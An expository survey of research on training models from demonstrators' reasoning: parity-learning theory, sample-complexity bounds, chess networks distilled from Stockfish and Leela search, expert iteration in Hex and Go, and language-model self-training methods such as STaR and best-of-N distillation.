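Noise makes parity hard to learn from final answers alone, even with Gaussian elimination, because a few wrong equations can ruin the solution. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) studies a demonstrator that adds the chosen bits one at a time and writes the running parity after each. Each step flips the result with probability η, and the flip carries into later steps. With η = 5% and ten chosen bits, the final answer is wrong 33% of the time.

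Yet seeing the demonstrator's working makes this problem easy. If the running parity changes at some step, the bit just added was probably a 1, so each step reveals one input bit with 5% noise. For each step, the learner looks for the input bit that agrees with the changes 95% of the time, rather than about half the time like the others. If the demonstrator always adds the bits in the same order and the noise rate is fixed below 50%, the learner can recover the hidden set of k bits with probability 1 − δ from a number of examples proportional to log(d/δ).

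Suppose the order varies between examples, as it might if several people wrote the solutions. Step 4 no longer refers to the same bit each time. But the total number of changes doesn't depend on the order, apart from noise, and it tends to be higher when a chosen bit is 1. By correlating this total with each input bit, the learner can recover the set from about

k log(d/δ)/(1 − 2η)²

examples, up to a constant factor. This works even if an adversary picks the orders after seeing all the inputs. Joshi and colleagues also show that some extra cost is unavoidable. With random orders and no noise, any method needs at least on the order of k log(d/k)/log(k + 1) examples.

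Ordinary four-layer transformers behaved similarly when trained on noiseless parities of 50, 75 and 90 bits out of 100. They reached 100% accuracy even with random orders, but the number of examples they needed grew roughly in proportion to k, the number of bits in the parity. With a single order, that number hardly depended on k.

Other mixtures can remove the benefit of written working entirely. Joshi and colleagues consider learners that produce one bit at a time, where each bit is 1 if a weighted sum of the preceding d bits is at least 0. Given one demonstrator's complete working, finding suitable weights takes polynomial time. But suppose there are two demonstrators who always agree on the final answer, and the first writes informative working only when the answer is 1, while the second does so only when it is 0. If the dataset uses the first demonstrator's solutions for questions with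 answer 0 and the second's for the rest, all the working is correct, but it is useless because anyone who knew the answers could have written it.

In this construction, learning to answer better than chance from the dataset would break a cryptosystem, even though every solution is labeled with its author's name. The learner can still train one model per author and output both models' solutions. One of these usually reproduces the right author's working correctly, but the learner can't efficiently choose between them.

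A second construction removes the bias in which demonstrators answer which questions, but it also removes their names. Each demonstrator marks one position in its working when the answer is 1, and each uses a different position. In the pooled data, the mark falls at random and again adds nothing to the answer. The proof needs a number of demonstrators that grows slowly with d. If someone sorts the solutions by demonstrator, one demonstrator's solutions are enough to learn from.

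Small batches of solutions from different authors can also work if the learner chooses the questions. In each round it requests solutions from one author, trains a rough predictor, and then concentrates on questions that the predictor gets wrong. A weighted vote of the predictors can reach any desired accuracy. Higher accuracy requires more rounds and more questions with answers, but no more written solutions from any one author.

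### How many examples the learner needs

A learner with unlimited computing time still needs enough examples to identify the right rule. In *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) study how the number of examples needed depends on the length of the reasoning. In their model, a fixed rule f adds one bit at a time to the input, and the T-th added bit is the answer. The learner trains either on the answer alone or on all T bits, but it is tested only on the answer.

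They measure the variety of a set of rules by its *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs for which the rules can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no outputs. If the set of possible rules f has a finite VC dimension, then with complete working the learner needs at most

(c/ε)(log 1/ε + log 1/δ)

examples to get its error below ε with probability 1 − δ. The constant c depends on the set of rules but not on T, so a thousand steps of reasoning need no more examples than ten. The constant can be large, in the worst case exponential in the VC dimension, though for linear rules it is much smaller. Joshi and colleagues credit a later paper by Zhiyuan Li with the optimal bound.

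When the learner sees only final answers, the number of examples it needs grows at most in proportion to T, the number of steps. Almost any slower rate is also possible. For nearly every natural growth rate r(T) between constant and linear, Hanneke and colleagues construct a set of rules whose answers have a VC dimension between r(T) and 2r(T). Going from ten steps to a thousand could therefore multiply the required examples by 100, 10 or 1, depending on the rules.

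These bounds don't distinguish informative working from empty working. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, define a quantity that does. For the demonstrator's rule h\* and another rule h, let

I(h\*, h) = −log P[h\* and h give the same working and the same answer].

The *CoT information* I(ε) is the smallest value of I(h\*, h) among all rules h that give wrong answers on more than a fraction ε of inputs. The number of examples needed scales as D/ε when the learner sees only answers and as D/I(ε) when it also sees the working, where D measures the size of the set of rules.

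Suppose there are a million candidate rules and the learner needs an error of at most 1%, with 99% confidence. A bad rule, meaning one with an error above 1%, gives the right answer on m random examples with probability at most e^(−0.01m), so about 1,840 examples are enough to rule out all the bad ones. If every bad rule also produces different working on at least half of the inputs, I(ε) is at least 0.69 and 27 examples that include the working are enough. But if a bad rule's working differs only where its answer differs, I(ε) is about 0.01 and seeing the working doesn't reduce the number of examples needed.

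None of this guarantees that an efficient algorithm can find the rule. About d answers are enough to determine a parity without noise, but gradient training on answers still fails to learn it.

### What the hardness results assume

Many hardness results in computer science rested on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which OpenAI and Anthropic refuted in October 2026. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each. According to ETH, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0. Computational Complexity's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as 2^O(n log log n/√log n), apart from a polynomial factor. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another algorithm that beats the ETH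 bound.

None of the results on transformers, parity and written working assumed ETH.

| Result | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| A single pass can't play the five-cup game at every length | TC0 and NC1 differ |
| A single pass with constant precision can't compute parity at every length | No unproved conjecture |
| Gradient training can't learn parity from answers | No unproved conjecture, but an adversary slightly corrupts the gradients |
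| Noisy parity is hard to learn from answers | This is itself a common assumption in cryptography |
| Mixed demonstrators can make written working useless | Either of two cryptographic assumptions |
| Numbers of examples needed | No unproved conjecture |

The first of the two cryptographic assumptions is that at least one of two lattice problems has no quantum algorithm that solves it, even approximately, in 2^o(N) time. A lattice is a regular grid of points in N dimensions, and the two problems are about finding or measuring short vectors in it. The second assumption is that a pseudorandom generator can be *local*, meaning that each output bit depends on only a fixed number of seed bits, even when the output is polynomially longer than the seed.

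The 3-SAT algorithms don't directly break the lattice assumption. Using 3-SAT to find a short vector with N coordinates would normally take about N log N variables, because each coordinate needs about log N bits. OpenAI's algorithm divides the exponent by less than √log n, which doesn't make up for the extra factor of log N. A side result by Joshi and colleagues assumes that it is hard to prove random formulas unsatisfiable. That assumption only rules out polynomial-time methods, so the new algorithms, which are much slower, don't contradict it.

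Both cryptographic assumptions would fail if P equalled NP, meaning that every problem with easily checked solutions was also easy to solve. Whether P equals NP was still an open question on 3 December 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that OpenAI released solutions to 372 other open problems in a single night, including several in complexity theory.

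The refutation of ETH has not made 3-SAT easier to solve in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's fastest algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which no computer could store.

### Approximate answers on typical inputs

The limits on a single pass can also mislead, by making a task look harder than it is in practice. They apply to answering every input perfectly, however large, whereas a learner usually faces inputs of limited size and can make some mistakes. Solving chess on an n × n board provably takes exponential time, so no fixed-depth transformer can play it perfectly for every n. But real chess has one board size, and networks without search can play it well.

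The results on mixed demonstrators also assume a worst-case distribution of questions. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge the common criticism that such results don't reflect how hard learning is in practice. The parity bounds do assume typical inputs, since all the bits are random, but few things people want a model to imitate resemble parity.

A computation's complexity class doesn't determine how much a learner gains from doing part of it. The cup game is probably outside TC0, but if the swaps are random, a network that follows all but one of them is still right in 60% of games, because the missed swap involves the ball's position 40% of the time. A blind guess would be right in 20% of games. Parity is inside TC0, but a network that misses one bit does no better than chance.

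## Chess networks trained on the output of search

Partial imitation is more useful in chess than in parity, because a network that learns only part of a search may still find a good move. Its playing strength can be measured in games against other programs. The learner and demonstrator also see the same board, so there is almost no information gap to confound the measurement.

### ChessBench

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues created ChessBench, a dataset for training chess networks on the output of search, for *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had the chess engine Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion labels, which would have taken a single processor about 24 years to compute.

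Each label is an estimated chance of winning. The network learns to predict which of 128 equal intervals the estimate falls into. To choose a move, a program runs the network once for each legal move, about 30 times on average, and plays the move with the highest predicted chance. It never examines the opponent's replies. The largest network has 16 layers and 270 million parameters. It can't have solved the test puzzles by memory alone, because only 1.3% of their starting positions appear in the training data.

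The table compares this network with its teacher and with two programs that learned by playing against themselves, AlphaZero and the open-source Leela Chess Zero. "Policy" means the program plays the network's top move after a single pass, and "value" means it evaluates the position after every legal move and picks the best move. A puzzle counts as solved only if every move matches the solution.

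| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| ChessBench network, 270 million parameters | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move (the teacher) | 2,711 | 99.8% |
| AlphaZero, policy | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero with search | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela with search | 2,858 | 99.6% |

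Under the usual Elo formula, a lead of d points gives an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), so the teacher would score about 91% against its student. Stockfish's rating rises to 2,935 when it can divide the same total time among its moves as it likes.

AlphaZero and Leela used 400 simulations per move in this test. That search added 693 points to AlphaZero's rating and 566 to Leela's, compared with playing the policy's top move. A longer search widens the gap. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) rates one network at 1,658 when it plays from its policy alone and at 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, though the last tenfold increase in searches added only 137 points. That paper's ratings are on a different scale from those in the table.

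### Ratings depend on the opponents

The ChessBench network's rating of 2,299 in the table comes from games against bots on Lichess. Against people on the same site, its rating is 2,895. An Elo rating predicts scores only within a pool of players who regularly meet, and people and bots on Lichess seldom play each other, so the two ratings are not directly comparable. Ruoss and colleagues offer two other possible reasons for the difference. People tend to resign lost positions, while many bots play on, which gives the network a chance to spoil its win. The network also makes occasional tactical blunders, which an engine may exploit more effectively than a person would.

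An early version of the paper was titled *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Arjun doubted the "grandmaster-level" claim, guessing that Lichess ratings run 200 to 300 points above the official ratings that decide who becomes a grandmaster. Arjun dropped the objection when one of the researchers replied that the network had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 at blitz and had lost only 2 of 365 games against people.

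Blitz favours a player that can't use extra time. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) prefer the word "master" because nobody has evaluated these networks in games with classical time limits.

### Copying the best move or valuing every move

Behaviour cloning here means training a network only on Stockfish's best move. In tests of 9-million-parameter networks trained on a million games, a cloned network solved 65.7% of puzzles, while one that predicted the value of every move solved 83.3%. But the value network had 1.6 billion training examples and the cloned network had 55 million, because each position provides a value label for every legal move but only one best move.

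Ruoss and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 40 million examples for each method. They also included a network that predicts the value of a position instead of a move. The ratings below are relative to behaviour cloning.

| What the network predicts | Same number of games | Same number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Value of each move | +492 | +252 |
| Value of each position | +257 | +264 |
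| Best move (behaviour cloning) | 0 | 0 |

With equal data, move values lose their advantage over position values, but cloning still trails both by about 250 points. Ruoss and colleagues suspect cloning trails because a best-move label leaves out the values of the other moves. They expect training on Stockfish's full distribution over moves to close most of the gap, but did not test this.

The methods also differ in how much computation the learner does when it plays. A cloned network chooses its move in one pass, while the other two run once per legal move. In the first table, Leela gains 126 points from evaluating every move instead of playing its policy's top choice, so the extra passes may explain much of the 250 points.

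### Depth, size and a slower teacher

Ruoss and colleagues tested the effect of depth separately from that of size by varying the number of layers and adjusting their width to keep the number of parameters constant. Puzzle accuracy rose from 62.3% with two layers to 76.2% with four and 81.3% with eight, but was 80.4% with sixteen. The initial rise fits the idea that a network can spread the steps of a search over its layers. The reason the improvement stops at eight is less clear. The sixteen-layer network may be limited by its narrow layers, and training may also fail to find a deeper procedure that the network could represent.

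The large networks show a similar pattern. Widening an eight-layer network from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 Elo points, while doubling the depth of the wider network added only 40.

Giving Stockfish more time to label the training data didn't help a small network either. With labels made at 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 seconds per move, the network solved 84.0%, 85.4%, 84.3% and 83.3% of puzzles. Chance could explain these differences in a test of a thousand puzzles.

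### Won games that the network fails to finish

One weakness comes from the labels, so more computation in the network would not fix it. When Stockfish finds a forced mate, it reports the number of moves, but ChessBench labels every such position as a 100% chance of winning. A mate in three therefore gets the same label as a mate in five. The network also has no memory of its previous moves, so it may begin one winning plan, switch to another, and eventually draw a won game.

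The games against people and bots used a workaround. When the network's top five moves all had a predicted chance of winning above 99%, and Stockfish confirmed this, Stockfish chose among them. The Lichess ratings therefore reflect a little help from search.

The network also has slightly less information than Stockfish. It receives only the current position, whereas Stockfish receives the earlier moves too when it plays. This matters because a game is drawn if the same position occurs three times. The researchers' program checks whether a move would cause a third repetition and, if so, sets the move's value to 50%, but the network still can't plan ahead to avoid being forced into a repetition.

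### A stronger network that computes less

In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a stronger network, Leela-CF, with 191 million parameters. Its training games came from an earlier Leela network that played against itself, searching 600 positions per move. For each position in these games, Leela-CF learned to predict how much of the search had gone to each possible move. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe, 2024) used the name Chessformer for an earlier design.

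| Player | Elo | Puzzles solved | Billions of operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela-CF, policy | 2,374 | 93.5% | 7.6 |
| Leela-CF, value | 2,466 | 97.2% | 152 |
| ChessBench network, 270 million parameters | 2,299 | 94.2% | 427 |

Monroe and colleagues fixed the ChessBench network's rating at its published value so that the rating scales would roughly agree. They report a puzzle score for the network slightly below the original 95.4%.

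Leela-CF outplays the ChessBench network with a single pass and less than a fiftieth of the computation. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, and one component adapts how information flows between squares to the way pieces move in the current position. In a test with networks of about 4 million parameters, the network with this component was 83 points stronger than one with a standard encoding of the squares. The gap between the ChessBench network and Stockfish was therefore partly due to the network's design, as well as to any limit on what one pass can do.

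Miłosz and colleagues describe the released Chessformer as the strongest searchless network in play against engines. A better network also improves search, an effect used in the training loop behind AlphaZero and Leela. The full Leela engine gained over 100 points when Leela-CF replaced an older network.

### Imitating human players

Monroe and colleagues also trained networks of this design to predict the moves of people on Lichess. Here the learner may lack information as well as computation, since its input doesn't include the player's plans. Adding the previous seven positions to the input raised the share of moves predicted correctly from 54.0% to 55.4%, and most of the improvement was in predicting the moves of weak players.

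Larger networks, by contrast, helped several times more with strong players than with weak ones. Monroe and colleagues suggest that weak players' moves are simple but inconsistent, which leaves little for a better model to learn, while strong players' moves are more consistent but harder to work out. All these networks had eight layers, so the larger ones were wider but no deeper.

### Why a search is an awkward model to copy

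Leela-CF learned from a player that searches, yet it has to play without searching. Miłosz and colleagues point out two problems with this.

The move that search selects may not suit a network that plays without search. Suppose a queen sacrifice wins only if six exact moves follow. The sacrifice is right for a search that will find those moves, but a network that misses one of them would do better with a quieter move. The training positions also come from games played with search, so the network has had less training on the positions its own mistakes lead to, which search would have avoided.

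The researchers tested the network on positions with a forced mate to see where it falls short. They used 20,000 positions for each mate length up to four moves and 4,465 for mate in five. The network had to find a move that kept the forced mate at every turn.

| Length of the forced mate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 99.9% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 77.2% | 58.0% |
| Rough accuracy on the first move | 99.9% | 98.9% | 93.7% | 83.3% | 75.2% |

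A mate in five requires five good moves in a row, but the network would still solve 99.7% of them if it found each move as reliably as it finds a mate in one. The bottom row gives estimates of how often it gets the first move right. After a correct first move, a mate in five becomes a mate in four, so each estimate is the score for that length divided by the score for mates one move shorter. This assumes that the remaining positions are about as hard as the shorter puzzles. The first move evidently gets harder to find as the mate gets longer. We would expect this if the network can work through only a limited number of steps, but long mates may also be rarer in its training games.

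In a set of 100,000 puzzles, the network ranked the correct move second in 71% of the positions where it chose a wrong one. Studies of a related network suggest that its later layers sometimes override a winning move that earlier layers had found.

### Training the network on its own games

Miłosz and colleagues tried to correct both mismatches by having the network play against itself without search. It played 1,024 games at once, and each of the 2,000 training steps used one move from every game. If a move improved the network's estimate of its prospects, training made that move more likely.

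Without any restraint, this method made the network put 99.9% of its probability on a single sequence of four opening moves, two for each side. The preferred version therefore adds a penalty, the forward KL from the original network to the new one, which discourages the new network from dropping moves to which the original gave substantial probability.

This version solved 94.9% of puzzles, up from 93.9%, and 81.4% of mates in four, up from 77.2%, but its rating rose by only 12 points. A variant that sampled moves differently during training gained 17 points, the most of any version. Both gains have a margin of error of about 8 points, and the researchers caution that the larger one is partly luck because it is the best result from many configurations, each trained only once. A 400-simulation search added hundreds of points to Leela's rating, so 2,000 steps of this training recovered very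 little of the gain from search.

The training also did not help with moves to which the original network had given a very low probability. A network that learns from its own games can reinforce a move only if it sometimes plays it. In 390 of the positions where the original network chose wrongly, it had given the solution a probability below 5%, and the new network solved none of them. Among the wrongly answered positions where that probability was above 30%, the new network solved about 41%.

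A reverse KL penalty produced equally strong players but lost more of the hardest solutions. If it sampled every move, the original network had a typical probability of 16.1% of playing out a whole mate in five. This rose to 16.9% with the forward KL and fell to 12.6% with the reverse KL.

Sampling moves weakens a chess network's play, because a long game gives it many chances to pick one of the poor moves to which it gives a small probability. Miłosz and colleagues had the original network sample its moves, and it gained 361 points when they added a rule that concentrates the probabilities on the top moves, most strongly when the result looks settled. This is far more than fine-tuning gained for any player that always chooses its top move.

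### Better at puzzles, worse at chess

As a control, the researchers trained the original network for the same 2,000 steps on puzzle solutions, excluding the puzzles in their tests. Its puzzle accuracy rose to 96.8%, a gain about three times as large as the one from self-play. On puzzles with a difficulty rating of at least 2,400, accuracy rose from 60.0% to 68.0%. But its playing strength fell by 258 points. In 1,000 games against the original network, it won 169, drew 101 and lost 730.

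Miłosz and colleagues attribute the loss to training on a fixed collection of positions instead of positions from the network's own games. Unlike most positions in a game, a puzzle always has a winning move, so the network may have learned to play for tactics that weren't there.

ChessBench contains a milder example of the same discrepancy. Its largest network and AlphaZero with search solve almost the same share of puzzles, 95.4% and 95.6%, yet their ratings differ by 171 points.

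Even head-to-head results can differ from what ratings predict. One version of the self-trained network had nearly the same rating as the original but beat it by 380 wins to 325, with 295 draws. The rating also counted games against all the other versions.

### What may not carry over from chess

These networks learned enough from search to play strong chess in a single pass, though well below the level of the search itself. But chess is a favourable case, because almost nothing is hidden from the learner and Stockfish can evaluate any move in a twentieth of a second, including bad moves it would never play. That speed makes it practical to collect 15 billion labels, which would be impossible with mathematicians who need an hour for each.

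Chess positions also have much in common, so a network can reuse what it has learned, but this helps only with familiar kinds of position. In Fischer random chess, the pieces move in the usual way but start in a shuffled order along the back row. The 9-million-parameter ChessBench network's rating against bots fell from 2,054 in standard chess to 1,539 in this variant.

Performance also depended on how often each position appeared in training. Ruoss and colleagues removed duplicate positions from their data. When they instead sampled positions as often as they occur in real games, which gives more weight to common openings, a small network's puzzle accuracy dropped from 83.3% to 49.9%.

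Finally, a chess player can often miss the best move without much harm, whereas a product with one wrong digit is wrong. The small network agreed with Stockfish's first choice in only 63% of test positions, but its other choices may have been nearly as good.

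## Expert iteration, in which the learner imitates its own search

In expert iteration, the demonstrator is the learner plus a search, so it gets stronger as the learner improves and then produces better targets for the learner to copy. Stockfish, by contrast, doesn't get stronger when a network learns to copy it.

### One round of the loop

The loop that Anthony and colleagues introduced has four steps:

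1. The network plays games against itself, and the program saves positions from them.
2. A tree search (MCTS) analyses each saved position, guided by the network's move probabilities.
3. Training moves the network's probabilities towards the share of the search that went to each move.
4. The improved network guides the next search, and the loop starts again.

AlphaGo Zero follows nearly the same steps, except that the search also chooses the moves in its self-play games.

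A search consists of many simulations, each of which follows one line of play from the current position. At every point in the line, AlphaGo Zero takes the move a with the highest

Q(a) + c · π(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)).

Here Q(a) is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through move a, π(a) is the network's probability for that move, n(a) is the number of earlier visits to it, and N is the total number of visits to all moves. The constant c sets how much the search explores. The second term steers the search towards moves the network favours and shrinks as visits to a move accumulate. If a favoured move leads to poorly evaluated positions, its Q falls and later simulations try other moves.

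The network then learns to predict the visit counts. Its loss in a position is

−Σ [n(a)/N] log π(a).

Here is an invented position with three legal moves and 1,000 simulations.

| Move | Network's probability | Average evaluation | Visits | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.45 | 300 | 30% |
| B | 30% | 0.60 | 600 | 60% |
| C | 10% | 0.55 | 100 | 10% |

The network's loss is 1.11. The lowest possible loss is 0.90, the entropy of the visit shares, and the network would reach it by giving the three moves probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10%.

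AlphaGo Zero's loss has another term, (z − v)², where z is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise, and v is the network's prediction of z. The next search uses these predictions to evaluate positions, so the results of real games keep correcting the search.

### Hex, where the network caught up once

The first search in Anthony and colleagues' Hex experiments used no network. On a 9×9 board, it ran 10,000 simulations per move and finished each with random moves. The researchers trained one network on the moves the search chose in 100,000 positions and another on its visit counts. Both failed to predict the search's top choice about 47% of the time, but the network trained on visit counts was 50 ± 13 Elo points stronger. Training on visit counts penalises a network less for confusing two moves that the search found almost equally good, so training can concentrate on the positions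 where the choice matters.

Another 300,000 positions, sampled from the network's own games, added 120 points and brought the network level with the search it had copied.

The researchers then used this network to guide the search. The guided search won 97% of games against the unguided one, although running the network halved the search's speed. Doubling the unguided search's simulations instead gave a win rate of only 56%. A 97% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 600 Elo points. The network was about as strong as the unguided search, so it was presumably about 600 points weaker than the guided search, its new demonstrator.

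From this starting point, expert iteration produced stronger networks than REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method that does not learn from search, and did so faster. In a longer run, later networks easily beat the searches that earlier networks had been trained to imitate. The final program combined the network with search and used no knowledge of Hex beyond the rules. It won 75.3% of games against MoHex 1.0, a version of the program that had won every Computer Olympiad Hex tournament since 2009, and 59.3% when MoHex had ten times as many simulations.

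### The gap of 2,000 Elo points in Go

After 40 days and 29 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero's network was still 2,130 Elo points weaker alone than with search. Taken literally, the Elo formula implies that the network alone would win about one in 200,000 games against the version with search. Lan, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Multiple Policy Value Monte Carlo Tree Search*, take this as a hint that better training of the network cannot easily replace search.

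In the tournament that produced this figure, the program searched for five seconds per move, but the network had learned from searches of 1,600 simulations, which took about 0.4 seconds each. Part of the 2,130 points therefore comes from the extra search time. Without search, the network was only 89 points weaker than AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015 using search on 176 graphics processors.

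*Policy Gradient Search* (Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the gap in strength between search and the network alone shrinks with training, using networks from three stages of one training run in 9×9 Hex. A search of 800 simulations was 481 Elo points stronger than the network alone early in the run, 244 points stronger about halfway through and 171 points stronger at the end. These numbers are only roughly comparable because each comparison has its own Elo scale. The gap also seems to grow with the size of the board. For fully trained networks of the AlphaZero type, search added 123 points on a 9×9 board and 269 on a 13×13 board, which is still smaller than the 19×19 board used in Go.

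### Why search stays ahead

Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, show that the visit shares approximate the solution of a simple problem. Among all probability distributions y over moves, find the one that maximises

Σ Q(a) y(a) − λ KL(π‖y).

The first term rewards moves that the search evaluates highly, while the second penalises moving away from the network's policy. The weight λ falls roughly as 1/√N, so a longer search relies less on the network. The solution is

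y(a) = λ π(a) / (α − Q(a)),

where α is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The visit counts in the invented position fit this formula with λ = 0.1 and α = 0.65. Move B, for example, gets 0.1 × 0.3/(0.65 − 0.60) = 0.6.

Suppose the network learns each target perfectly and the evaluations stay the same. Applying the formula again gives the targets of later rounds.

| | A | B | C |
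|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| Target in round 1 | 30.0% | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Target in round 2 | 13.3% | 78.8% | 7.9% |
| Target in round 3 | 5.6% | 88.7% | 5.7% |

Each time the network matches the target, the next search produces a new one. Search leaves the policy unchanged only if y(a) = π(a), which requires Q(a) = α − λ for every move the network might play. So either the network always plays the same move, or the search assigns the same value to every move the network might play. The formula also keeps a move's probability at zero if the network gives it zero probability. So that the search can try every move, AlphaGo Zero mixes 25% random noise into the network's probabilities at the start of each search.

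In practice the evaluations do change, because a better network judges positions deeper in the tree more accurately, and this moves the target further. The network also can't fit every position perfectly. Silver and colleagues describe training as projecting the search's policy back onto the functions that the network can represent, and this projection may lose some of the improvement. If each round of training loses as much as the search has just added, the network stops improving even though every search still finds better moves. AlphaGo Zero's ratings don't show how much of its gap would have closed with more training.

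Visit counts are coarse when the search is short. With five simulations, they can only express probabilities in multiples of 20%. In the Atari game Ms Pacman, Grill and colleagues got better results with five simulations per move by training on the exact solution y instead of visit counts. With 50 simulations, the choice of target made no noticeable difference.

A network trained with more computation can reach the same level of play with less search. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 Hex networks of different sizes and tested them with searches of up to 512 nodes. On a 9×9 board, ten times as much training computation reduced the search computation needed for the same level of play by a factor of about fifteen. According to Jones, the reduction isn't even larger because a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to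 improve play in all of them.

Extra training doesn't remove the gap between a network and its own search, because a player that searches benefits from the training too. In Jones's experiments, players with a 64-node search gained about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in training, until they approached perfect play. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that strength grows similarly with training computation in Connect Four and Pentago.

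### Language models that check against known answers

In language models, sampling many answers usually takes the place of search. A written answer has no win or loss to judge it by, so developers need another way to tell good answers from bad ones.

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, a few worked examples of written reasoning. The model then attempted every question in a training set with known answers, and the researchers kept the attempts that ended in the right answer. They trained the original model on these attempts, used the trained model to generate a new set, and repeated the process until performance stopped improving.

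On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, this raised accuracy to 72.5%, compared with 60.0% for GPT-J trained to answer directly and 73.0% for a fine-tuned model 30 times larger. On addition with up to five digits, the model reached 89.5% after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% when trained on answers without working.

A matching answer is weaker evidence than a won game. CommonsenseQA has five choices per question, so a random guess passes the filter 20% of the time, whatever reasoning came before it. The model also learns nothing from a question it never gets right. For these questions, Zelikman and colleagues told the model the answer, asked for reasoning that led to it, and removed the hint before training. Accuracy on addition problems rose faster with this method. But the hint is privileged information, so the demonstrator has more information than the learner as well as more computation.

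V-STaR, which *RL-STaR* (2024) lists among the successors to STaR, trains a separate model on both correct and incorrect solutions to judge new ones. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that STaR-style training often makes calibration much worse.

### Training on the best of N samples

In *best-of-N distillation*, developers sample N answers to each question, score them, and train the model on the best one. Suppose the model gets a question right in 10% of attempts and the scoring is perfect. The best of 16 samples is then right 81% of the time. A model that imitated this process exactly would be right 81% of the time on its first attempt. The best of 16 new samples would almost always be right, so the model would again have a better target to imitate, as in board games. But if the model starts with a success rate of 0.1%, the best of 16 samples is right only 1.6% of the time.

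If the right answers are unknown, the model can score its own samples. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call the result of training on these scores *sharpening*. In the simplest version they analyse, an answer's score is the log-probability the original model gives to the whole answer.

Self-training can't add information, but a model can still learn from itself because it can assign a high probability to an answer without being able to find it easily. Suppose an answer starts with X 60% of the time and with Y 40% of the time. Two equally likely continuations follow X, so each of those answers has a probability of 30%. One continuation follows Y 90% of the time, so that answer has a probability of 36%. A model that always picks the most likely next word starts with X and misses the most likely answer. Computing the probability of a given answer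 is easy, but finding the most likely answer is NP-hard in the worst case.

Huang and colleagues tested seven models on six tasks. The most likely of 50 sampled answers was often more accurate than the answer the model produced by always choosing the most likely next token. In some of these cases, they also fine-tuned the model on the selected answers, and it then answered more accurately without generating 50 samples.

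Sharpening helps only if the answers to which the model assigns high probability tend to be right. In a reinforcement-learning version, the ideal new policy is proportional to the old probability raised to the power 1 + 1/β, where β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its old policy. With β = 1, two answers with probabilities of 60% and 40% move to 69% and 31%, which makes the model less accurate if the second answer is right.

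Huang and colleagues prove that fine-tuning on selected samples works if the original model already gives the best answers enough probability. The reinforcement-learning version can work without this condition if it deliberately explores unlikely answers. The chess network that trained on its own games had the same difficulty with moves it rarely played.

### Teaching a language model with a game search

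Tree search, like sampling, can produce better demonstrations. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, trained language models on tree searches from four small board games, including Connect 4 and a simplified Othello. A game-playing network searched each position with 50 simulations. A program then replayed the search's main lines under the rules of the game, discarded any record it couldn't reproduce, and turned the rest into written explanations that compare the chosen move with an alternative. The replay guarantees that the moves are legal and have the stated consequences, but whether the chosen move is the best depends on the quality of the search.

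The researchers compared ordinary fine-tuning on these explanations with on-policy distillation. The teacher in the distillation was a frozen copy of the language model that had also read the explanation. As a control, they applied the same method to the moves of a simple rule-based player. Each cell below gives the win rate in 15 games not used in training, followed by the average score on six mathematics tests.

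| Model | Before training | Fine-tuning on search | On-policy, rule-based player | On-policy, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 15%, 24.1 | 20%, 30.3 | 35%, 33.9 | 45%, 36.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 45%, 48.3 | 55%, 46.8 | 45%, 51.0 | 55%, 51.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 53.7%, 74.9 | 16.4%, 75.4 | 55.8%, 74.9 | 62.7%, 75.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45%, 19.5 | 45%, 20.2 | 50%, 19.3 | 50%, 19.2 |

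The smallest model tripled its win rate and gained 12.5 points in mathematics, but most of this improvement didn't depend on search. The rule-based player alone produced 20 of the 30 points in win rate and 9.8 of the 12.5 in mathematics. Some of the gain may come from learning the required format, since a badly formatted move counted as a failure. Search made no difference to Llama's win rate.

The win rates of three of the four models are multiples of 5%, so each rate may rest on as few as 20 games. If so, the 10-point advantage of search over the rule-based player amounts to two games. The method also stops after one round, because the language model never guides the search and the demonstrator stays the same.

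### A person helped by copies of the model

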